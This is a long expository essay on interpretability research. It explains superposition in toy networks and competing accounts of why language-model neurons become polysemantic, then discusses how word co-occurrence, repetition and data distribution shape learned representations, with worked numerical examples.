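Elhage and colleagues' small artificial network is the standard demonstration of superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the network a list x of feature strengths, most of them zero. A matrix W compresses the list into fewer dimensions, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

> x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The bias b is a vector that is the same for every input, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the output x′ as close as possible to x. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW measure how much the reading for one feature picks up another, which researchers call interference.

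In one experiment, the network had two dimensions in which to store five features of varying importance. When the features were usually present, it gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

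A simplified calculation shows why rarity matters. Suppose the five features are equally important, each is present with probability p independently of the others, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present.

- Dropping a feature costs p(1 − p) in average squared error, because the network can do no better than to output p every time. Storing two features and dropping three therefore costs 3p(1 − p).
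- Two features with opposite directions can share one dimension. If only one is present, the network reads it perfectly, because ReLU removes the negative reading of the other. If both are present, they cancel out and the network misses both, for a squared error of 2. Two such pairs and one dropped feature cost 4p² + p(1 − p).
- In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31. Let each direction have a squared length of 1.45 and each bias be −0.45. A feature that is present alone then has a reading of 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its two neighbours have readings of 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45 = 0. The other two readings are negative, so ReLU removes them.

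The pentagon therefore makes errors only when at least two features are present. Two neighbours both get a reading of 1.45 instead of 1. Two features that are not neighbours cancel out, and the absent feature between them gets a false reading of 0.45. Adding up all the combinations gives these average squared errors:

| Probability p that a feature is present | Two features stored | Two opposite pairs | Pentagon |
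|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The best arrangement changes in the same order as in the experiment. For rare features, dropping one adds error roughly proportional to p, the probability that it is present. Overlap adds error roughly proportional to p², because two features have to be present at once. As features become rarer, sharing therefore adds less error relative to dropping a feature.

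The two dimensions in this model are not strictly neurons, because no nonlinear function acts on them separately. But each dimension responds to at least four of the five features, however we rotate the pentagon. In a layer of real neurons, Elhage and colleagues expect the nonlinear function to align features with neurons and superposition to push them out of alignment. They found both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in their toy models, but wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

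A network can also avoid sharing by leaving features out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that, in the same toy model, directions have to overlap only once the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

If superposition is the cause, a neuron may begin with one meaning and gain another as the network learns more features than it has neurons. Rarer features should tend to be learned later, since they reduce the loss less. A new feature can share a neuron with an old one with little interference if the two rarely occur together, whether or not their meanings are related. We would therefore expect most pairings to look arbitrary and to differ between training runs.

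### Sharing a neuron when there is room

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways this can happen, including when feature directions don't overlap but aren't aligned with the neurons. For example, the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are at right angles, so two neurons have enough room for both features, yet each neuron responds to both. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by overlap between feature directions instead of by what single neurons respond to.

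In 2023, Lecomte and colleagues proposed that neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. According to the summary in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), the starting weights can place a neuron near several concepts even if the network has enough capacity for all of them.

To estimate how often this could happen, suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and must represent 100 features, and each feature settles on whichever neuron happens to respond to it most at the start. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the same neuron, so about five pairs should share a neuron even though at least 900 neurons remain unused. Doubling the number of neurons would halve the expected number of shared pairs but not eliminate them. If superposition were the only cause, no features would need to share a neuron, because the layer has more neurons than features.

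If a neuron comes to respond to two features through an accident of this kind, it should already respond to both more than most neurons do at step 0, and both responses should then grow. As under superposition, the pairing should not depend on what the features mean. Training from a new random initialization should produce different pairs.

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) show more generally that a network can be polysemantic even when this is unnecessary. They compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix and trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover the features. On average, eight features were present at a time. They scored each neuron by dividing its strongest response to any feature by the sum of its responses to all features. For example, a neuron whose response is 1 to one feature and 0.1 to each of two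 others scores 0.83. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates reached practically the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. With the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. With low learning rates, the networks had many polysemantic neurons, most of which responded to most of the features. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what these neurons were doing. The neurons do not look like Lecomte and colleagues' accidental pairs, so the two results probably involve different processes.

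The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases. A neuron with a bias of −0.5, for instance, becomes active only when its weighted input exceeds 0.5, so weak interference from other features doesn't activate it. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at around −1, and the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried. This is good evidence that the starting weights and training settings can determine which of several equally good solutions a network reaches.

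However, even the most monosemantic networks kept a small group of highly polysemantic neurons, roughly as many as there were input numbers. In a harder task, where the network had to calculate absolute values, the solutions were no longer equally good, and the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss. Features also shared neurons more when they were so common that a typical example contained more features than input numbers.

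Jermyn and colleagues also tracked the number of monosemantic neurons during training. When some features were much rarer than others, the number kept rising well after the loss had levelled off, because the network was still learning rare features, which hardly affected the loss, and representing each with its own neuron. Rare features can therefore appear late without sharing a neuron. If a neuron starts responding to a second feature late in training, that is only weak evidence for superposition unless we also know that the layer had too few neurons to give each feature its own.

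### Growing from one meaning into the next

Cammarata of Goodfire proposes that most apparent polysemanticity comes from recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows like a tree branch that sprouts smaller branches. The main example is a neuron in a language model that first detected "iy", then also "diy", which shares its spelling, and then "do it yourself", which shares the meaning of "diy". Someone who noticed only the responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" in the finished network would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

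The idea comes from a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata et al., 2021). Cammarata had not watched neurons develop during training at the time, but reports that the idea has held up in every case examined since.

Gradient descent could plausibly produce this kind of growth. Suppose a neuron is active on "diy" and raises the probability of words such as "project" and "tools". These words are also likely after "do it yourself", so the loss falls if the neuron becomes active there too. Training needs to change only the weights that activate the neuron, because its effect on the output is already useful. A neuron for Korean text would not already have this useful effect.

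Cammarata also revisited InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers found some of the best-known polysemantic neurons. The two kinds of evidence here bear on different questions.

The first comes from watching neurons during training. Cammarata retrained the original architecture, which still produced messy late layers, then looked for the least legible neurons and followed their development. They turned out to be taking on new meanings that were reasonable and adjacent to their existing ones. These hard cases are stronger evidence than a few tidy examples would be, but whether meanings are adjacent is a judgement, and someone who already knows a neuron's final meanings may easily find a connection between them.

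The second comes from comparing finished networks. Cammarata had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. But 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret after architectural changes that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata concludes that architectural problems had made the later layers overflow.

Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader concepts rather than to combinations of unrelated things. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific cars.

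Superposition and recursive generalization both allow for a network having limited capacity, but they differ on what a neuron then responds to. Superposition predicts that a small network should combine features that rarely occur together, such as cars and Korean text, while recursive generalization predicts that it should draw fewer distinctions. The size comparison supports recursive generalization for this network.

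However, this does not conflict with the toy model. The five features in my simplified version are independent, so no broader concept covers two of them, and a neuron has no related meaning to expand to include. Real images contain many kinds of car that have a lot in common. A toy model with families of related features would be a fairer comparison, because the network could then either merge features within a family or overlap features from different families.

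The result may also be specific to image classifiers, whose last layers have to separate the classes. A language model's neurons have to help predict tens of thousands of tokens in very different contexts.

### The dispute over finished language models

Cammarata's essay set off a dispute about how many neurons in language models have a clear meaning. It reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones, and about 7% had two related functions. About 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

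Counting the two poles of each neuron separately gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons. If 90% of poles have a single function and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have a single function in only 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the function may differ between positive and negative activations. Counting poles separately is reasonable because the two signs push the model's output in opposite directions, but the result does not mean that 90% of neurons are monosemantic.

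The figure also depends on how many weak activations one includes. Cammarata gives the example of a Titanic neuron that also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to technologies of the era, such as steam engines. With only strong activations included, about 97% of poles in some small samples were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a looser standard than responding to only one thing, because it also allows a pole to respond to several related things.

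In a companion paper, Tigges and colleagues studied a different model, the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. They traced which earlier neurons activated a given neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They also used descriptions of neurons to write text that activated those neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

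They describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic. One neuron responds mostly to Colorado but in rare cases to "Tornado". The two words share their last three letters, so the neuron may have first responded to one and then come to respond to the other because of the spelling, or the pairing may be an accident. We can't tell which from the finished model alone, but studying earlier checkpoints might help settle it.

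At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Their standard differs from Cammarata's. Their "John" neuron is active on both computer security and scripture, but it counts as contributing one concept because it promotes the same word in both. It could still be polysemantic by the usual definition, which is based on the inputs that activate a neuron.

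These results fit earlier evidence that neurons are useful units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace circuits. But sparsity doesn't show that each neuron has one clear meaning. A model could use few neurons for each token even if each neuron had five unrelated meanings, as long as only one of them was relevant at a time.

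*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests how general the sparsity result is across 23 open models of various sizes. It measures how many neurons a model has to keep for each token, with loss allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number kept still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, or dense, models.

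The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also looked less sparse when the count included the shared expert, a block that processes every token and that they had left untouched. Their rule then kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

The rise in numbers could make a complete explanation of a large model's prediction much longer, but it does not show that the individual neurons are less clear. Larger models may use more neurons because they draw finer distinctions, as Cammarata's larger image networks did. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

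The scaling study also found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the model sent to their expert. In two such models, grouping the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the grouping. For example, a neuron that responds to both German and computer code might appear to respond only to German because its expert never receives code. inneratom-ai has not tested this in the Qwen model, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it.

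Other researchers objected to the broader claim that networks are now much easier to understand. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises several reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

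Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Someone could know 90% of the words in a foreign language and still be unable to follow an argument in it. Similarly, to explain a model's behaviour, researchers need to know how hundreds of thousands of active neurons combine, as well as what individual neurons respond to.

Potts's objection is stronger against the account of why neurons have several meanings. For example, Cammarata now attributes InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron to a V shape that cat faces and cars share. Most pairs of concepts share something if one looks hard enough, so the explanation needs a test it could fail. One could check whether the neuron responds to plain V shapes, and whether it did so at early checkpoints, before it responded to cats or cars.

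A neuron that detects a single word can also look polysemantic if it is judged by whether its inputs have related meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs with different meanings may share a word form. A neuron for the word "bank" would respond to text about both rivers and loans, so a measure that counts concepts would score it as polysemantic.

### Which history would tell the explanations apart

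All the figures for language models in the dispute come from fully trained networks. They show how often neurons have several meanings, and in some cases whether those meanings seem related, but not how the neurons acquired them. The "iy" neuron and the retrained InceptionV1 neurons are evidence about how neurons develop during training, and Jermyn and colleagues' training curves show how monosemantic neurons accumulate in a toy model. No one has yet taken a representative sample of language-model neurons and counted how many developed in each way.

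The three explanations make different predictions about a neuron that ends up with meanings A and B:

| | Superposition | Accident of initialisation | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| When B appears | When the layer runs short of room | At or near the start, along with A | After A |
| Link between A and B | Seldom present together, otherwise arbitrary | Arbitrary | Related, perhaps through a chain |
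| Intermediate meanings | Not needed | Not needed | Appear between A and B |
| Effect of more neurons | Sharing can stop once there is enough room | Sharing becomes rarer but continues | Neurons become more specific |

The most informative observation is therefore the order in which A, B and any intermediate meaning appear. Researchers could test it as follows:

1. Choose neurons at random from those with at least two apparently unrelated meanings in the finished model.
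2. Ask a judge who has not seen the checkpoints to suggest inputs that might connect the two meanings, such as "diy" for "iy" and "do it yourself".
3. As a control, ask the judge to connect meaning A of one neuron with meaning B of another.
4. Run all these inputs through every checkpoint and record when each neuron starts to respond to A, to B and to the suggested connections.

If recursive generalization is common, neurons should often respond first to A, then to the connection and finally to B, and they should respond much less to the connections suggested for the mismatched pairs. If a neuron starts responding to B late without first responding to any connection, superposition becomes more likely. If it already responded to both A and B more strongly than other neurons in its layer at step 0, that supports an accident of initialisation. The comparison with other neurons is necessary because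 every neuron in a random network responds slightly to many things.

If the checkpoints are too far apart, the neuron may seem to start responding to "diy" and "do it yourself" at the same time. The judge might also miss the right connection. Either problem would make recursive generalization look like superposition, so failing to find an intermediate is weaker evidence for superposition than finding one is for recursive generalization.

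Existing training studies provide only hints about why a neuron comes to respond to several things. In BLOOM, several languages came to share neurons for the same concept, which resembles a neuron expanding to related meanings, but Riemenschneider and Frank chose a new set of neurons at each checkpoint rather than following the same ones. Ge and colleagues found changes in feature dimensionality that fit superposition, but they studied directions in the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

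Several causes can also shape the same neuron. Chance may decide which neuron first detects "iy". That neuron then starts responding to "diy" as well because the two are related, and it may later come to respond to something unrelated because the network is short of room. Retraining from several random starts would help separate these causes. A different neuron would probably detect "iy" in each run, but if relations in the data determine what it responds to next, those additions should tend to be similar across runs.

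Changing the training data would be a stronger test. Researchers could take a checkpoint at which the neuron responds only to "iy" and continue training twice, once on the original text and once with every occurrence of "diy" removed. If the neuron came to respond to "do it yourself" through "diy", it should do so only in the first run.

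## How the make-up of the training data shapes what forms

Removing every "diy" from the training text would test how one neuron acquired its meanings. More broadly, researchers have studied how properties of a whole dataset affect what a network learns, such as how often things occur, how much data there is and which words appear together. Some have measured these properties in existing data and compared them with what a network learned. Others have varied them deliberately, which gives better evidence of cause.

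In an early study of image networks, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained networks to classify scenes and found neurons that detect objects, although nobody had taught the networks about objects. Their explanation is that scenes consist of objects, so detecting a bed, for instance, helps to recognise a bedroom. The study observed trained networks and didn't isolate which property of the photographs was responsible. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) later questioned whether such units are really object detectors. Bau and colleagues' comparison of networks trained on scenes and on objects is better evidence that the images matter, although the labels differed too.

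### How often two things occur together

In language models, researchers have linked frequency to the way a model represents facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied about two dozen relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Let s be the model's activations at a middle layer on a subject such as "France", and let o be its activations at the last layer, just before it predicts "Paris". They asked whether a single linear formula works for every country:

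> o ≈ Ws + b

They estimated the matrix W and the vector b from eight examples. Then they used the formula to edit the model's activations on one subject so that it would give another subject's answer, such as "Tokyo" instead of "Paris", and recorded how often this worked. W is a map for the whole relation, not a single direction, but it gives a direction for each change of answer.

The researchers then counted how often each subject and its object appeared together in the training data. For two OLMo models, they searched about 2 trillion tokens batch by batch to get a count for each of eight checkpoints. A relation's average count correlated with the success rate of the edits at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. On average, edits worked more than 90% of the time once the count passed about 1,000 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo,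 2,000 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Relations that passed the threshold early in training were very likely to have a good linear map already, so a good map can form without a long training run.

This evidence is correlational. Merullo and colleagues state that they can't draw causal conclusions, because that would require expensive retraining on altered data. Besides frequency, the relations differ in how familiar their terms are. Countries and capitals are familiar words that appear in many contexts, while most stars and constellations have rare names. The correlation is higher for pairs than for single terms, which is evidence against familiarity as the whole explanation, but frequent facts may also appear in more uniform wording.

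A model can also produce correct facts without a good linear map. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time after a few examples, but only 44% of the edits worked. Each star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues also tried to infer frequencies from the quality of the linear maps. They could predict how often an object occurred to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Their predictions for subject–object pairs were only marginally better than guessing the average, even though pair counts had the strongest link with linearity. The pair counts varied less, which made the average a good guess.

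One could test the causal claim by choosing half of the countries and removing from the training data most sentences that mention both one of those countries and its capital. If the linear map still worked for those countries, that would mean the frequency of the relation as a whole matters more than the frequency of each pair.

### Amount of data and repetition

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model of superposition on an unlimited supply of new examples. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of model on limited datasets. The model stored individual training examples in superposition when the dataset was small, and stored features when it was large. At sizes in between, it went through double descent, a pattern in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again.

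Storing examples works well at first because overlapping directions cause errors only when the things they represent appear together, and the network processes one example at a time. A LessWrong discussion of the paper therefore describes a single example as the sparsest possible feature.

A simplified calculation shows why this becomes harder as the dataset grows. Suppose the model has two dimensions and T training examples with no features in common, and spaces their directions evenly around a circle. To give an example a reading of 1 and its neighbours readings of 0, each direction needs a squared length of

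> 1 / (1 − cos(360° / T))

This is 1.45 for five examples, as in the pentagon of the previous section, but 507 for 100 examples. With 100 examples, the directions have to be about 19 times as long, and a small error in angle is enough to confuse one example with the next. Storing features avoids this problem because the number of features doesn't grow with the number of examples.

These are controlled synthetic experiments, so we can be fairly confident that the dataset caused the change in this model. But Anthropic calls the work a very preliminary investigation in its summary. *More findings on memorization and double descent* replicated some of the findings, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* revisited the regime between the two extremes. The LessWrong discussion mentions an extension by Adam Jermyn, in which some of the data repeats and the model stores both examples and general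 features. This mix is closer to ordinary training text, which contains some passages many times and others once.

Dataset size and repetition are hard to separate because, for a fixed length of training, the network processes each example more often when the dataset is smaller. It is also unclear whether language models store memorised passages in this way, since their features are not independent like those of the toy model.

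### Clusters, rare items and learning from context

Repetition can also happen within a single passage. A name that appears once in a news story will probably appear again soon, even if it is rare in the language as a whole. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such patterns lead a network to learn from its context.

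Each training sequence contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters from many alphabets, then a ninth image whose label the transformer had to predict. In the basic version, each character had the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. But in some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times with its label, so the network could also find the answer earlier in the sequence.

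After training, they measured the two skills separately. To test lookup, they gave the network new characters with arbitrary labels. To test memory, they gave it a familiar character that had not appeared earlier in the sequence. They then varied the training data in several ways:

- A larger share of bursty sequences improved lookup and weakened memory.
- Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect.
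- Lookup also improved when each character had several possible labels, with one of them used consistently within a sequence.
- More variation between images of the same character generally improved lookup too, even though it made the task harder.

When all characters were equally common, networks that were good at memorising characters were worse at looking up new ones, and vice versa. They could do both when a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so that the tenth most common character appeared a tenth as often as the most common one. The networks then memorised the common characters and looked up new ones. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law.

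Chan and colleagues controlled the data, so we can attribute these differences to it, but not always to one property. Adding characters also made each one rarer, so the second result doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of rarity. The data also wasn't enough on its own, since recurrent networks, an older architecture, didn't learn to look up labels when trained on the same sequences. These tests measure behaviour, so they don't identify the heads or directions responsible.

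Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained two-layer transformers on 1 billion tokens of web text and measured induction heads directly. They fed the models random sequences repeated twice and recorded how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time.

The first experiment used real training text, selected so that a chosen share of passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. A larger share led to stronger induction heads but didn't significantly change when they began to form. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. However, passages without repetition probably also differ in subject and style, so the selection may have changed more than the amount of repetition.

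To control repetition more precisely, they generated text from a table of how often each token follows another on the web. They varied two quantities, which the earlier "Captain Ivarsson" example can illustrate. Frequency is the share of tokens that, like the second "Captain", repeat an earlier token. Reliability is how often the token that followed the first time, here "Ivarsson", follows again. Across 60 models, the boundary between forming and not forming induction heads was roughly

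> reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At this boundary, the fitted attention score is half its maximum. The same token must follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are.

Reliability mattered more than frequency. A frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 gives as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9, but only the second produced induction heads. So the number of repetitions matters less than whether they help predict the next token.

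In a third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues varied other properties of entirely artificial languages. When each token in the underlying language was independent of the one before it, induction heads did not form according to the attention measure, even with a frequency and reliability of 0.9. Other measures showed partial copying. Close to the boundary, heads formed only if the language had both a Zipf-like distribution and categories of similar words.

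Training settings can also affect when the heads form. Aoyama and colleagues found that the start depended on the number of sequences in a batch (B) and the number of tokens in a sequence (C), but not on the size of the model:

> tokens before formation = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula predicts that induction heads begin to form after about 0.8 billion tokens, around step 390. This is well before the window that Olsson and colleagues' results suggest, steps 1,200 to 2,400. If two models trained on different datasets form induction heads at different times, the difference may therefore be due to their batch sizes.

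### Simple statistics first

Datasets contain simple regularities, such as the average colour of each class of images, and complex ones, such as the arrangement of the parts of a face. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks learn the simple ones first by training image classifiers on ordinary images and evaluating them on altered ones.

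One test used images from one class whose pixel values had been adjusted to match the distribution in another class. A dog picture adjusted to match goldfish pictures still looks like a dog to us, with slightly reddish fur. But between roughly training steps 16 and 4,096, the networks tended to assign such images to the class whose pixel distribution they matched. The effect was strongest around step 512.

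Another test used generated images that matched a class only in simple statistics, such as the average value of each pixel and the correlations between pixels. For a dataset of small photographs, the generated images looked nothing like airplanes, dogs or ships to a person. Networks early in training could still classify many of them, but lost this ability later as they came to rely on more complex regularities.

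For text, the simplest statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, then of token pairs. Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia models on text generated from these frequencies alone. During training, the loss on this text first fell and then rose, as it had for the image networks, presumably because the models had begun to rely on structure that the generated text lacked. The loss later fell below its earlier minimum, which they attribute to in-context learning. The initial fall fits Ge and colleagues' finding that Pythia learns word and pair frequencies before most of its features form.

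Belrose and colleagues changed the test data but not the training data, so their experiments are good evidence of which regularities a network relies on at each training step, but not of why it learns them in that order. The network may favour simple regularities whatever the data. Belrose and colleagues partly explain the order this way, arguing that complex statistics should have little effect on the loss of a newly initialised network.

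In an earlier experiment, Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on simplified versions of a dataset. Early in training, these networks performed about as well on the real data as networks trained on the real data. This confirms that complex regularities in the data contribute little at first, but the reason could still be the network rather than the data.

### How word co-occurrence produces a direction

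In word embeddings, we can calculate the learned directions from the data. A word embedding gives each word a single vector, based on which other words tend to occur near it. The best-known method is word2vec. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified word2vec slightly so that they could solve its training mathematically. For each pair of words i and j, they define

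> M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur together, and P_i P_j is what it would be if they were independent. Training adjusts the vectors w_i so that the product w_i · w_j is as close as possible to M_ij for every pair.

Suppose a corpus has only four words, all equally common, and we count how often each pair occurs close together:

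| | December | ski | August | beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 40 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| ski | 30 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| August | 5 | 5 | 40 | 30 |
| beach | 5 | 5 | 30 | 40 |

If the words were independent, every count would be 20. M is the difference between the actual and expected counts, divided by their average:

- For a word with itself, it is (40 − 20) / 30 = 0.67.
- For two words from the same season, it is (30 − 20) / 25 = 0.4.
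- For two words from opposite seasons, it is (5 − 20) / 12.5 = −1.2.

Suppose each word's vector has just one coordinate, which starts at 0.02 for "December" and at 0 for the others. While the coordinates are small, training changes each one in proportion to the sum of M_ij w_j over all four words. The first changes are therefore proportional to 0.013 for "December", 0.008 for "ski" and −0.024 for both "August" and "beach". The winter words move up and the summer words move down, and each further step reinforces the pattern. The coordinates settle at 0.93 for the winter words and −0.93 for the summer words. The model now has a direction for the season, although the data contains no season labels.

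In mathematical terms, the list (1, 1, −1, −1) is an eigenvector of M, because multiplying M by it gives the same list times a constant. The constant, called the eigenvalue, is 3.47 here. Two weaker eigenvectors separate "December" from "ski" and "August" from "beach", each with an eigenvalue of 0.27. A model with more coordinates learns these too, but later. The time needed to learn an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is about

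> (1/λ) ln(λ / s²)

where s is the strength of the direction at the start. With s² = 0.001, the season direction takes 2.4 units of time and each of the finer distinctions takes 21.

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The three strongest directions corresponded to biography, government and geography, while much weaker ones were hard to interpret. The simplified model learned directions similar to those of word2vec and completed 65% of a standard set of analogies correctly, compared with 68% for word2vec. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because what the model will learn can be predicted from the co-occurrence table alone. Word embeddings learn from nothing else, so another explanation is unlikely.

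The data can determine which directions form, but whether they form one after another also depends on the architecture and the loss. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) derives a similar sequence for a simple network with two layers of weights, which learns to separate animals from plants before birds from fish. A network with a single layer learns all these distinctions at about the same time. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to a simplified model of next-token prediction, where changing how the loss weights errors also makes the model learn everything at once.

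### Why deleting the obvious examples may change little

Models represent some concepts with more than one direction. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. As a result, the two strongest directions are equally strong. We can think of one as separating winter from summer and the other spring from autumn. Month number k has coordinates proportional to cos(2πk/12) and sin(2πk/12) along these directions, so the months form a circle.

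They then removed all co-occurrences between months from a table for 25,000 words of Wikipedia. A 1,000-dimensional embedding still arranged the months in order around a circle. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) The four-word example shows how this can happen. If we set M to 0 wherever both words are months, the strongest direction puts "December" at 0.59, "ski" at 1.02, "August" at −0.59 and "beach" at −1.02. "December" is still opposite "August" because it occurs with "ski" and seldom with "beach".

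In word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains this by treating each word as a set of attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, that affect its co-occurrences independently. Suppose two royal words occur together 1.2 times as often as chance, and a male and a female word 0.9 times as often as chance. Then "king" and "queen" occur together 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as often as chance. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each attribute gets its own direction and the analogy holds exactly in this model.

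Chiang and colleagues had already tested this by removing every sentence in real training data that contained both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". The analogies still worked. Many other words can carry the same information, so deleting the most obvious examples is a weak test of whether a kind of data produced a direction.

### From word embeddings to language models

Karkada and colleagues found similar circles of months in the internal activations of large language models. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) studied hierarchies such as organism, animal and bird. They assumed that words closer together in the hierarchy occur together more often, and confirmed that this is true on average. From this, they derived that one strong direction should separate plants from animals, and weaker ones should separate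 flowers from trees and birds from fish. They found this pattern in word embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model from Google.

For language models, this evidence is a correlation between predicted and observed shapes. Park and colleagues offer a rival explanation based on what the directions do. A model should be able to switch from birds to fish without changing how likely it is to mention an animal at all, so the direction separating birds from fish must be at right angles to the direction for animals. Nava and Wyart reply that the pattern also appears in simple word embeddings, so it need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Co-occurrence is therefore a plausible cause in language models too, but nobody has established this by changing the co-occurrences in a language model's training text and retraining it.

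The theory also leaves out context, because it describes a table with one row per word. Language models can use the surrounding words to tell whether "May" is a month, and Karkada and colleagues found that the representations of the months then become more circular from layer to layer, which the theory can't explain.

The theory also does not directly predict the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found. M depends on ratios, so multiplying every count in the table by ten leaves it unchanged. A direction may need many occurrences because a few give a noisy estimate of how strongly two words are associated. With a tenth of the data, for example, the expected count for "December" and "beach" would be 2, and the actual count would probably be 0 or 1. M would then be −2 or −0.67, so a single sentence could change it greatly.

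## Tracing a unit to training examples and testing the link

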